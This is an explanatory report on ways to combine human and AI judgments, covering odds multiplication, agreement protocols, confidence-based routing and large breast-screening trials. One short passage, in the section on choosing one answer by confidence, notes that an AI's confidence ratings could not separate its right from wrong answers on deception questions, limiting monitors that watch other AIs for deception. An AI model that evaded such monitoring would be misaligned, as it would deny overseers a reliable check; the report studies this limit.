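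Averaged over the two findings, and after subtracting the cost of readings, the policy beat the best single option by 0.025 when human input had no cost and by 0.028 at a cost of 0.02. At a cost of 0.10 or more, the policy was identical to using the AI alone. These differences are small and come from 65 X-rays in one split of the data, so another split could give different results.

The scoring method may also exaggerate what radiologists add, because it rewards confident answers over calibrated ones. If a finding has a 70% chance of being present, a reader who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a reader who says 100% scores 0.70. So a radiologist who gives more extreme probabilities than the AI can score higher without knowing more. Before using such a policy to assign work, a hospital should repeat the comparison by measuring the errors that matter to it, such as missed findings and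 false alarms at its own operating threshold.

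## Combining probabilities and exchanging them over several rounds

Routing uses the AI's confidence to decide who judges a case. A protocol can also ask the person for a probability and combine it with the AI's. Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan shows a tumour and the AI classifies it as clear. Counted as votes, the two judgments cancel out, and a second radiologist has to break the tie. If the radiologist gives a 55% probability of a tumour and the AI gives 3%, the disagreement is much easier to settle without another reading.

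### Multiplying odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If two estimates are calibrated and rest on independent evidence, then

combined odds = person's odds × AI's odds / prior odds

where the prior odds are those before anyone has looked at the case. With even prior odds, estimates of 0.7 and 0.8 have odds of 2.33 and 4. Their product is 9.33, a probability of about 0.90. Averaging would give 0.75, less than the AI's own estimate, even though the radiologist's evidence also points to a tumour.

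Dividing by the prior odds matters when a condition is rare, because both estimates already take its rarity into account. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each put one patient's chance at 45%. Both would vote "healthy". But each has found evidence that raised the chance from 10% to 45%, and together their evidence raises it to 86%. Any voting rule that uses only the two answers would treat this patient the same as one whom both consider almost certainly healthy.

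The formula gives the wrong answer when the evidence overlaps. In the first example, suppose the radiologist and the AI both relied partly on the same shadow, which by itself doubles the odds of a tumour. Multiplying their odds counts the shadow twice. Counting it once gives odds of 4.67, or 82%. If the AI had already used everything the radiologist saw, the right answer would be the AI's 80%. Counting shared evidence twice is the mistake people make through correlation neglect, and its size can't be worked out from the two probabilities alone.

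### Why calibration is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether some other fixed rule could reliably combine calibrated probabilities without information about how they vary together. A rule is "reliable" if its yes-or-no decisions are never less accurate than those of the least accurate member, on any set of cases. They proved that a reliable rule must always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident member can therefore each be less accurate than the least accurate member on some sets of cases.

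In an invented example, two hospitals each have 150 scans, and the radiologist and the AI give the same probabilities of a tumour at both.

| Radiologist | AI | Scans | Tumours, hospital 1 | Tumours, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 0 | 10 |

At both hospitals, the radiologist and the AI are calibrated. Each gives 50 scans a 60% chance of showing a tumour, and 30 of those do. Of the 100 scans that each puts at 10%, 10 show a tumour. Each is right on 120 of the 150 scans, or 80%.

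Averaging the probabilities, multiplying the odds and following the more confident member all give "clear" for the 20 disputed scans. At hospital 2 this is right, and the team's accuracy rises to 87%. At hospital 1 every disputed scan shows a tumour, and accuracy falls to 73%, below that of either member. Calling the disputed scans tumours would reverse the two results. A hospital can't tell from the probabilities which situation it is in, but it could find out from a few dozen scans with known outcomes.

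The example also shows why certainty is an exception. The radiologist's estimate of 10% is correct on average, but at hospital 1, patients given that estimate always have a tumour when the AI's estimate is 60%. Even a calibrated estimate of 1% could be badly wrong in some subset of cases, and only a calibrated estimate of exactly 0% or 100% is guaranteed to hold in all of them. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a protocol in which one party decides and the other overrules only obvious errors. However, the certainty has to be justified, and in the fact-checking experiment it often wasn't.

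The theorem shows that a guarantee needs either independent judgments or data on how often each combination of the members' judgments occurs with each true answer. Nobody can make a radiologist and an AI independent when they look at the same image, so in practice a hospital that wants a guarantee needs the data. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that combinations usually fail.

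### Learning the weights

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method for learning from past cases how to combine a person's judgments with an AI's. The model assumes that the person and the AI each have a score for every possible answer, and that the right answer tends to score higher. It estimates how much higher, how noisy the scores are, and how strongly the person's scores correlate with the AI's. It uses the AI's scores directly and infers the person's from their chosen answer and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The combination achieved complementarity on data from 145 people and five image classifiers, which sorted 1,200 photographs with different amounts of added noise into 16 categories.

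The correlation also limits how much a team gains from more members. In *Balancing Humans and Machines*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for the accuracy of a team whose members are equally accurate and equally correlated. If each member is 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, a team of three reaches about 85%, a team of five about 86%, and a team of any size at most about 88%. Without correlation, three members would reach about 93%. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but it shows why adding a different kind of member can raise accuracy more than adding another good one of the same kind.

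Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the Bayesian model with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. For a choice between two options,

log odds of the first option = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

Here x_H is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second, and x_M is the same for the machine. The regression estimates the weights β from past cases. Adding log odds is the same as multiplying odds, so this is a version of the earlier formula with adjustable weights, which can be smaller for a member whose evidence duplicates someone else's. The regression takes seconds to fit, while Yáñez and colleagues (2024) estimated in an earlier version of the paper that the Bayesian model would take 12 to 13 days.

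They tested the method on predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. Each of 100 cases paired the real abstract of a published paper with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the results. The 171 neuroscientists each judged three cases and rated their confidence on a slider, giving 503 usable answers. Three Llama 2 models, released in 2023, chose the version whose wording was more predictable to them, and the size of the difference in predictability served as their confidence. To test each case, the researchers fitted the weights on the other 99.

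The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a neuroscientist improved every team of one, two or three models. Pairing a model with a neuroscientist also improved accuracy more than pairing it with another model, because the same cases tended to be difficult for different models. When the researchers combined only the choices, without the confidence ratings, teams with a person no longer did reliably better than teams without one.

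On the blurred photographs, using confidence made no difference to how well human-machine teams did, and machine-only teams did better without it. The image classifiers gave high scores to almost everything, so the scores carried little information. Before asking people to rate their confidence on every case, a hospital should check that confidence predicts accuracy for both the people and the machines. Yáñez and colleagues chose cases on which the language models' lead over people was smaller, and left out the strongest models, because a person can add little to a far superior machine. Their results show that a somewhat less accurate person can help, but give little idea of how much a neuroscientist would add to a leading model today.

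### Ranked lists of diagnoses

Doctors often list several possible diagnoses instead of choosing between two. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for the same cases. Software matched different names for the same condition, then scored every diagnosis by adding up

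weight of the source / position in the source's list

Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists the clot, heart failure and pneumonia. Pneumonia scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the clot scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the clot comes first. Position in the list is used as a rough measure of confidence.

The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this with different splits. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had judged only a few cases. Adding a single physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Replacing one physician in a group with the best model also improved the group's results.

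The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it. Wrong answers also affected the combined result less than they do on yes-or-no questions. Two readers who are wrong about whether a scan shows a tumour must give the same wrong answer, but two who misdiagnose a fever can give thousands of different ones. Physicians and models therefore tend to agree more often on the correct diagnosis than on any particular wrong one.

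The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. Adding five physicians also requires five human readings per case. The researchers suggest consulting another physician only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure, as in a tie-break.

The methods need different amounts of data.

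| Method | What the person reports | Data for setting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying odds | A probability | The prior odds, and enough cases to check calibration and independence |
| Bayesian model | An answer and a confidence level | Human and AI answers to cases with known outcomes |
| Logistic regression | An answer and a confidence rating | About 500 answers to 99 cases in the neuroscience test |
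| Weighted lists | A ranked list | About 400 cases in the vignette study |

### Using confidence to choose one answer

Teams can also use confidence to choose whose answer to use. In a test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence. At least three people also answered each question and rated theirs. The researchers used 40% of the questions to calibrate both sets of ratings and to choose confidence thresholds below which the team would consider using the human answer. They tested the rules on the other 952 questions.

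The best rules beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points, or about four more correct answers out of 952. The researchers estimated that they had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. The rules used the AI's answer on at least 93% of the questions.

People could have contributed more if the rules had used their answers on the right questions. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was 37.7% accurate, but a perfect choice between its answer and the human majority's on each question would have raised accuracy to 53.3%. The confidence ratings didn't identify enough of the questions where the human answer should have been used. On the deception questions, they were no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A system that monitors other AIs for deception therefore can't rely on this kind of confidence to decide when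 to call a person.

### What an exchange of estimates can reveal

A protocol can let the person and the AI respond to each other's estimates instead of combining two final probabilities. The AI gives an estimate, the person replies with their own, the AI revises, and they continue until the estimates are close enough.

The theory goes back to Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that taking turns to announce estimates leads to agreement, and Scott Aaronson proved an upper limit on how many rounds this takes.

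An estimate can be informative even if it hasn't changed. In a standard example, adapted here to a repair job, a machine has failed from one of nine equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 9. An AI and an engineer want the probability that the cause is 3 or 4. The AI's test shows only whether the cause is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The engineer's test shows only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. Each knows how the other's test works, and the true cause is 1.

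1. The AI's test points to 1–3, so its estimate is 1/3. The engineer learns that the reason isn't 7, 8 or 9, because the estimate would then have been zero.
2. The engineer's test points to 1–4, so the engineer's estimate is 1/2. This rules out 5 and 6, for which it would have been zero.
3. The AI's estimate is still 1/3. If its test had pointed to 4–6, only reason 4 would now be left and its estimate would have risen to 1. The engineer can therefore rule out 4.
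4. The engineer's estimate falls to 1/3, and they agree.

Two parties can agree without having pooled everything they know. Suppose a patient is ill only if exactly one of two tests is positive, and each test is independently positive half the time. A doctor sees one result and an AI sees the other. Both estimate a 50% chance of illness, so they agree immediately, although the two results together would show whether the patient is ill. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes protocols in which two parties share only their predictions and still end up at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses all their information. In this example, no linear formula does better than always estimating 50%, so the guarantee would not improve the diagnosis.

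### Agreement without perfect reasoning

Real doctors are not perfectly rational, and most AI models are not designed to reason about what a doctor's reply implies. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with a weaker condition called conversation calibration. For example, among all cases in which the AI estimated 80% and the doctor replied "60%" in the next round, the event should occur 60% of the time. The same must hold for every pair of successive estimates, in every round, and for the AI's replies to the doctor.

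Under this condition, each revision improves accuracy by a known amount:

fall in average squared error = average squared difference between the two estimates

If a doctor replies with 60% to an AI's 80%, the difference is 0.2, so the average squared error over such cases falls by 0.04. The error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't continue for long. If the two sides want to come within ε of each other on all but a share δ of cases, they need at most

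rounds = 1 / (ε²δ)

The limit is 1,000 rounds for coming within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases. It covers the worst case, and ordinary exchanges could be much shorter. In the example with estimates of 0.7 and 0.8, a doctor and an AI who know that their evidence is independent both reach 0.90 after one reply each. The paper also covers a version in which the doctor names a preferred action, such as a biopsy, instead of a probability. The limit is then 1/(εδ), where ε is measured by how good the actions are. For the same values, this gives 100 rounds.

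Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that can make any prediction model approximately meet the condition, as long as it receives the true outcome after each case and is given enough cases, but no algorithm can do this for the person. The radiologists who treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information would probably fail the condition, as would the overconfident fact-checkers. When the person fails it, the two sides can still converge, but they are not guaranteed to be more accurate when they do.

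The squared-error formula also shows when another round stops being worthwhile. A revision of 20 percentage points reduces the squared error by 0.04, but one of 5 points reduces it by only 0.0025, and each requires another human response. Many revisions don't affect the decision. If a clinic orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%, a doctor who estimates 60% and an AI that estimates 80% have no reason to continue.

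The first estimate is also the only independent one. Once the doctor has seen the AI's 80%, the doctor's next estimate includes some of the AI's evidence, and multiplying the odds would count that evidence twice. A hospital that wants to combine estimates by formula should therefore use the ones recorded before the exchange.

### Requirements set by the user

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, drop the aim of agreement, because the person is responsible for the decision and may stop whenever they like. In each round the person gives a short list of possible answers, and the AI replies with a list of its own. The user sets two limits:

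- how often the AI's list may leave out a true answer that the person had listed, which the paper calls "counterfactual harm"
- how often it may fail to supply a true answer that the person had missed, which the paper calls a failure of "complementarity", in a narrower sense than usual

The AI includes an answer if its estimated probability is high enough, with one cut-off for answers on the person's list and another for the rest. The method adjusts the cut-offs after each conversation, once the true answer is revealed. If the limit on harm is 5%, leaving out a true answer makes the AI's next list more inclusive, and it takes 19 conversations without such an error to undo the change. With a typical setting, the method guarantees that the error rate will exceed the limit by at most 1.1 percentage points over the first 1,000 conversations and at most 11 points over the first 100, however the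 person behaves.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average, so any single conversation can still go wrong. The method can also meet both limits by making the AI's lists longer. For example, a list of every possible disease would never leave out the right one. Both rates are calculated over all conversations, including those in which the person needed no help, so if doctors miss the answer in 30% of cases, the AI can meet a 30% limit on failures to supply the answer without ever supplying it.

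In a test of the method, fifty people estimated how many triangles, squares or stars an image contained. They saw the image for one second, named a range of three consecutive numbers, saw the AI's list together with the image for another half second, and revised their range. After a second list from the AI, they gave a final answer. In the version with strict limits, people whose first range was right abandoned it in 5% of trials if the AI had kept the right number on its lists, and in 35% if the AI had dropped that number. This gap may be partly because the AI dropped the right number on harder images. But the researchers assigned people to the versions at random, and those with the stricter limit on harm abandoned right answers less often. The paper doesn't report whether people with the AI did better than the AI alone.

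### Groups of people with an AI

Unlike voting or weighting, a discussion can produce an answer that nobody had at the start. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports this from two question-answering tournaments. Nine teams of experienced quiz players competed with the help of AI systems that other participants had built. On discussion questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AIs before giving its final answer.

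| | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the two AIs, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.5% |
| Team's first answer or at least one AI | 80.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

In 5.5% of cases, the team's final answer was right even though its first answer and both AIs' answers were wrong. This more than made up for the right answers that teams rejected, so teams did slightly better than a perfect rule for choosing among the three original answers. Players sometimes used a fact from an AI's explanation to work out their own answer. The researchers recorded only the answer the team agreed on, so the 5.5% may include cases in which one player had thought of the right answer but the others had talked them out of it.

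Players were right only 52% of the time when they relied on the AIs' confidence scores to decide. Teams did better by learning about their partners. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 88% over the tournaments. The teams were in effect collecting the joint data that the impossibility result requires. However, a team's mistake could be much harder to correct when an AI repeated it. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other was right, the team failed to switch in about 60% of cases.

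The tournaments favoured teamwork between people and AI. The organisers had asked for questions on which the two would have different strengths, and the AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ordinary questions and a stronger AI, the players would have less to add.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave students one minute to answer each of 19 logic puzzles alone, then two more minutes with a simulated AI, either individually or in groups of four. The AI was right on 13 of the puzzles. "Group-first" groups discussed each puzzle for a minute before seeing the AI's answer, while "AI-first" groups saw it at the start of the two minutes.

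| | Before discussion or AI | After discussion | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | not reported | no discussion | 69% |
| Group-first | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| AI-first | 58% | not measured separately | 79% |
| AI alone | | | 68% |

The groups' starting figures come from combining members' separate answers according to their confidence. The AI-first groups finished four points ahead but had started eight points ahead, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI-first order was better. The experiment was also very small, with six groups according to the paper, though its statistics imply seven. Neither kind of group beat the AI by a statistically significant margin.

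The time limits allow an estimate of how much human time each round took. In the group-first groups, the minute of discussion took four person-minutes per puzzle and added about one right answer per 50 person-minutes. The minute with the AI added about one per 23 person-minutes. Compared with accepting the AI's answers, the whole process took two to three hours of human time per extra right answer, because four people spent three minutes on every puzzle, including the many that the AI had already solved.

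## What happened when protocols were used in medical screening

Most of the comparisons so far relied on recorded answers, volunteers or a small set of images. In breast screening, researchers have tested protocols on hundreds of thousands of women whose care depended on the result.

Breast screening suits such tests because there are many cases, few of them show cancer, and European programmes already use two readers, which gives researchers an established procedure to compare with. The UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* puts the British total at about 2.1 million screens a year. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that using two readers doubles the labour although most results are negative, at a time when more women are becoming eligible and many regions are short of breast radiologists.

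Many missed cancers are also found eventually. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that is diagnosed before the next round is due. Cancer registries record these cases, so researchers can count them a few years later.

Trials of these protocols have to be large because cancer is rare. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women and AI raises detection by 20%, a trial with 10,000 women in each group would find about 50 cancers without AI and about 60 with it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

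### Sorting mammograms for one reader or two

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish screening sites. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how mammograms moved through the AI group:

1. A commercial AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale that put about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
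2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
4. Radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together.
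5. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

The protocol therefore combined routing with advice both before the radiologist's judgment (the score) and after it (the marks). Unlike the routing rules described earlier, it never let the AI decide a case alone. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

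The first results cover cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also reports interval cancers.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
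| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Screen readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only seven more false alarms, with 44% fewer human readings. A protocol that keeps at least one human reading for every woman can't cut readings by much more than half, so MASAI came close to the limit. Larger reductions require the AI to clear some women without a human reading. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

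The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded, with a 95% interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

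Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, so the AI brought their diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused symptoms, so finding them would have led to treatment the women didn't need. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many there were of each kind, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Any additional cancer found at screening raises it, even one that would never have caused harm.

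The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began. About half of the in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. The next screening round should provide more evidence. If the AI mostly found cancers early, fewer should remain to be found then.

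MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and most of the radiologists read over 5,000 examinations a year. The software also failed on 342 mammograms, which then went through standard double reading. A programme that cuts staff to match the expected drop in reading work would still need readers for such cases.

### Clearing normal cases and catching missed ones

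The German study PRAIM tested a protocol that kept both human readers. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, both discussed it with at least one head radiologist, and the woman was recalled only if the suspicion remained. For radiologists who used its viewing software, the AI labelled the least suspicious mammograms, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal" in the list of cases to read. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% clear, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

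The safety net is a form of human-first advice that appears only when the AI strongly suspects a cancer the reader has dismissed. In the AI group, its cases narrowed as follows:

| Stage | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| AI rated the case highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it clear and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after the discussion | 541 |
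| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

About 38% of the women recalled after a radiologist accepted an alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up, which will also provide the first data on interval cancers.

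Radiologists sent 8,032 of the mammograms that the AI had labeled "normal" for discussion anyway and recalled 1,905 of the women. About one in 95 of those recalled had cancer (20 women). Relying on the label would have spared the other 1,885 women a recall but missed the 20 cancers.

### Why PRAIM needed so much adjustment

Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram. Researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the viewer. The next table shows how much the comparison between groups depends on adjusting for the radiologists' choices.

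| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Some radiologists used the AI viewer for the mammograms labelled "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because notes made in one program didn't display properly in the other during discussions. The switching left the AI group with more easy cases, which made the AI look less useful for finding cancer than it was.

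Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the "normal" label and for which radiologists had read each mammogram. They gave the most weight to cases that could plausibly have been in either group. After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The unadjusted recall rate was 16% higher with AI, but the adjusted rate was 2.5% lower, probably because the radiologists who used the AI most already recalled more women.

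Several checks support the adjusted result on cancers. Other statistical methods gave similar results, and a test that should have shown no effect showed almost none. The safety net found 204 cancers among 260,739 women, or 0.8 per 1,000, which would account for most of the adjusted difference of 1.0. But the adjustment can't correct for reasons for switching software that the researchers didn't record. For example, a radiologist might have switched because they noticed something worrying in an unlabelled mammogram.

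More than half of the extra cancers detected in PRAIM were in situ cancers, an early kind that may never become invasive, compared with fewer than a third in MASAI. Adjusted detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, the most common in situ cancer, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance.

Two radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM. The 56.7% reduction in reading workload for which the study is sometimes cited is an estimate for a hypothetical protocol in which nobody reads the mammograms the AI labelled "normal". The researchers calculated that detection under this protocol would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Their calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as they did in the study, although they would see far fewer normal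 ones.

The study measured reading times only in the AI viewer. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms labelled "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. Some of that difference would exist without AI, because an ordinary-looking mammogram takes less time to read. Without times for the comparison group, the study can't show how much time the label saved.

### Replacing one of two readers

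ScreenTrustCAD tested whether an AI could replace a radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, while the AI read it independently as a third reader. A case went to a consensus discussion if the AI's score passed a set threshold, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

Two radiologists and the AI had all judged the same women, so Dembrower and colleagues could compare how many cancers different combinations would have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist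 and the AI would also have recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists.

This design removes differences between groups of women, which a randomised trial can only balance on average. However, no woman's mammogram went to just one radiologist and the AI, so the saved reading was calculated rather than observed. A radiologist who is the only human reader may behave differently from one who knows that a colleague will read the same mammogram.

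The result for the AI alone raises the question of how much accuracy people add, as did the tie-break datasets, where they often added little to the AI. However, "AI alone" in ScreenTrustCAD meant that the AI would have cleared women without human involvement, but any recall would still have followed a consensus discussion.

### What each comparison tests

The three studies all compare screening with and without AI, but they change different parts of the protocol.

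| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Randomised | Observational, adjusted | Same women, several combinations |
| Human readers before any discussion | One for most women, two for the riskiest tenth | Two | Two in the study, one in the protocol assessed |
| What radiologists see from the AI | Scores and marks | Labels and alerts | Nothing |
| Cancers found | +29% | +18% | +4% |
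| Recalls | +8% (could be chance) | −2.5% (could be chance) | −4% |
| Reading saved | 44%, measured | None in the number of readings | One of two first readings, calculated |

PRAIM keeps the number of human readers the same, so it mainly tests whether radiologists do better with AI than without it. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, tests the same thing. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in AI-STREAM detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. ScreenTrustCAD tests replacing a reader with AI, without giving the other readers AI advice.

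MASAI compared a complete protocol with double reading. Because the trial was randomised, there is good reason to credit the protocol with the extra cancers detected, but the trial can't show which part of the protocol was responsible. The marks may have drawn attention to small tumours, the scores may have made radiologists look harder at risky cases, or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1% may have prevented radiologists from dismissing correct warnings. That instruction applied to about 530 women, and the group had 1,110 recalls in total. A third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the same scores and marks, would have shown what was lost, if anything, by removing most of the second readings.

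*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and gets a detection ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but advises against using the figure because the trials addressed different questions. The advice is sound, since an average of the effects of replacing a reader and assisting one doesn't describe any protocol a hospital could adopt.

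Results from routine use in Denmark are consistent with those of MASAI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, with AI, detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. These results are observational, so other changes in the programme could have contributed.

### The English trial of two protocols

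EDITH, a much larger trial, launched in November 2026 and has no results yet. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that the trial began in Cambridgeshire and will extend to 30 sites.

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women and describes three groups:

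- In the standard group, two experts read each mammogram.
- In the second-reader group, one expert reads the mammogram and the AI takes the place of the other.
- In the triage group, the AI's score comes first. One expert reads mammograms with a low score and two read those with a high score, and the experts can see the AI's assessment.

A third expert or a panel arbitrates disagreements about recall. In the triage group, every mammogram with a very high score also goes to arbitration, whereas radiologists in MASAI had instructions to recall nearly all women with such scores. Arbitration takes more work than automatic recall but should spare some women unnecessary tests.

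Every site will use all three protocols, with each whole clinic day randomly assigned to one of them. Each site will also be randomly assigned one approved AI system. EDITH is therefore the first of these studies that could compare two ways of using the same AI in the same clinics. Its main analyses compare each AI protocol with standard reading, so comparing the two AI protocols directly would require an additional analysis.

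The researchers will test whether each AI protocol finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a difference they chose to match MASAI's, and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They will also measure arbitrations, reading volume, costs and interval cancers. Because English women usually attend screening every three years, a full count of interval cancers takes longer than in Sweden. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, so the count can't be complete before late 2031, when the AI systems tested will be several years old.

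The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut patient delays. Even if both AI protocols saved one reading for every woman, EDITH would save 440,000 readings over three years, about 3.5% of the 12.6 million first and second readings that British screening needs in that time. The trial also adds work at first. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that sites begin with a period in which two experts read each mammogram and may also consider the AI's result.

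### When the second reader sees the first reader's marks

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists couldn't see what the AI had flagged. Sossavi and colleagues instead had the second reader start from the first reader's marks. The first reader was either the AI or one of five radiologists, chosen at random for each case. Four other radiologists then confirmed, removed or added marks. They knew whether the marks came from a person or the AI in only half of the cases.

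| | Radiologist first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| First reader's specificity | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Second reader agreed with the first | 92.8% | 80.3% |

Starting with the AI gave worse final decisions, mainly because the AI raised many false alarms. The researchers had set its threshold to match the sensitivity of the human first readers, and this AI could reach that sensitivity only with a much lower specificity. Second readers removed many, but not all, of the false alarms. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

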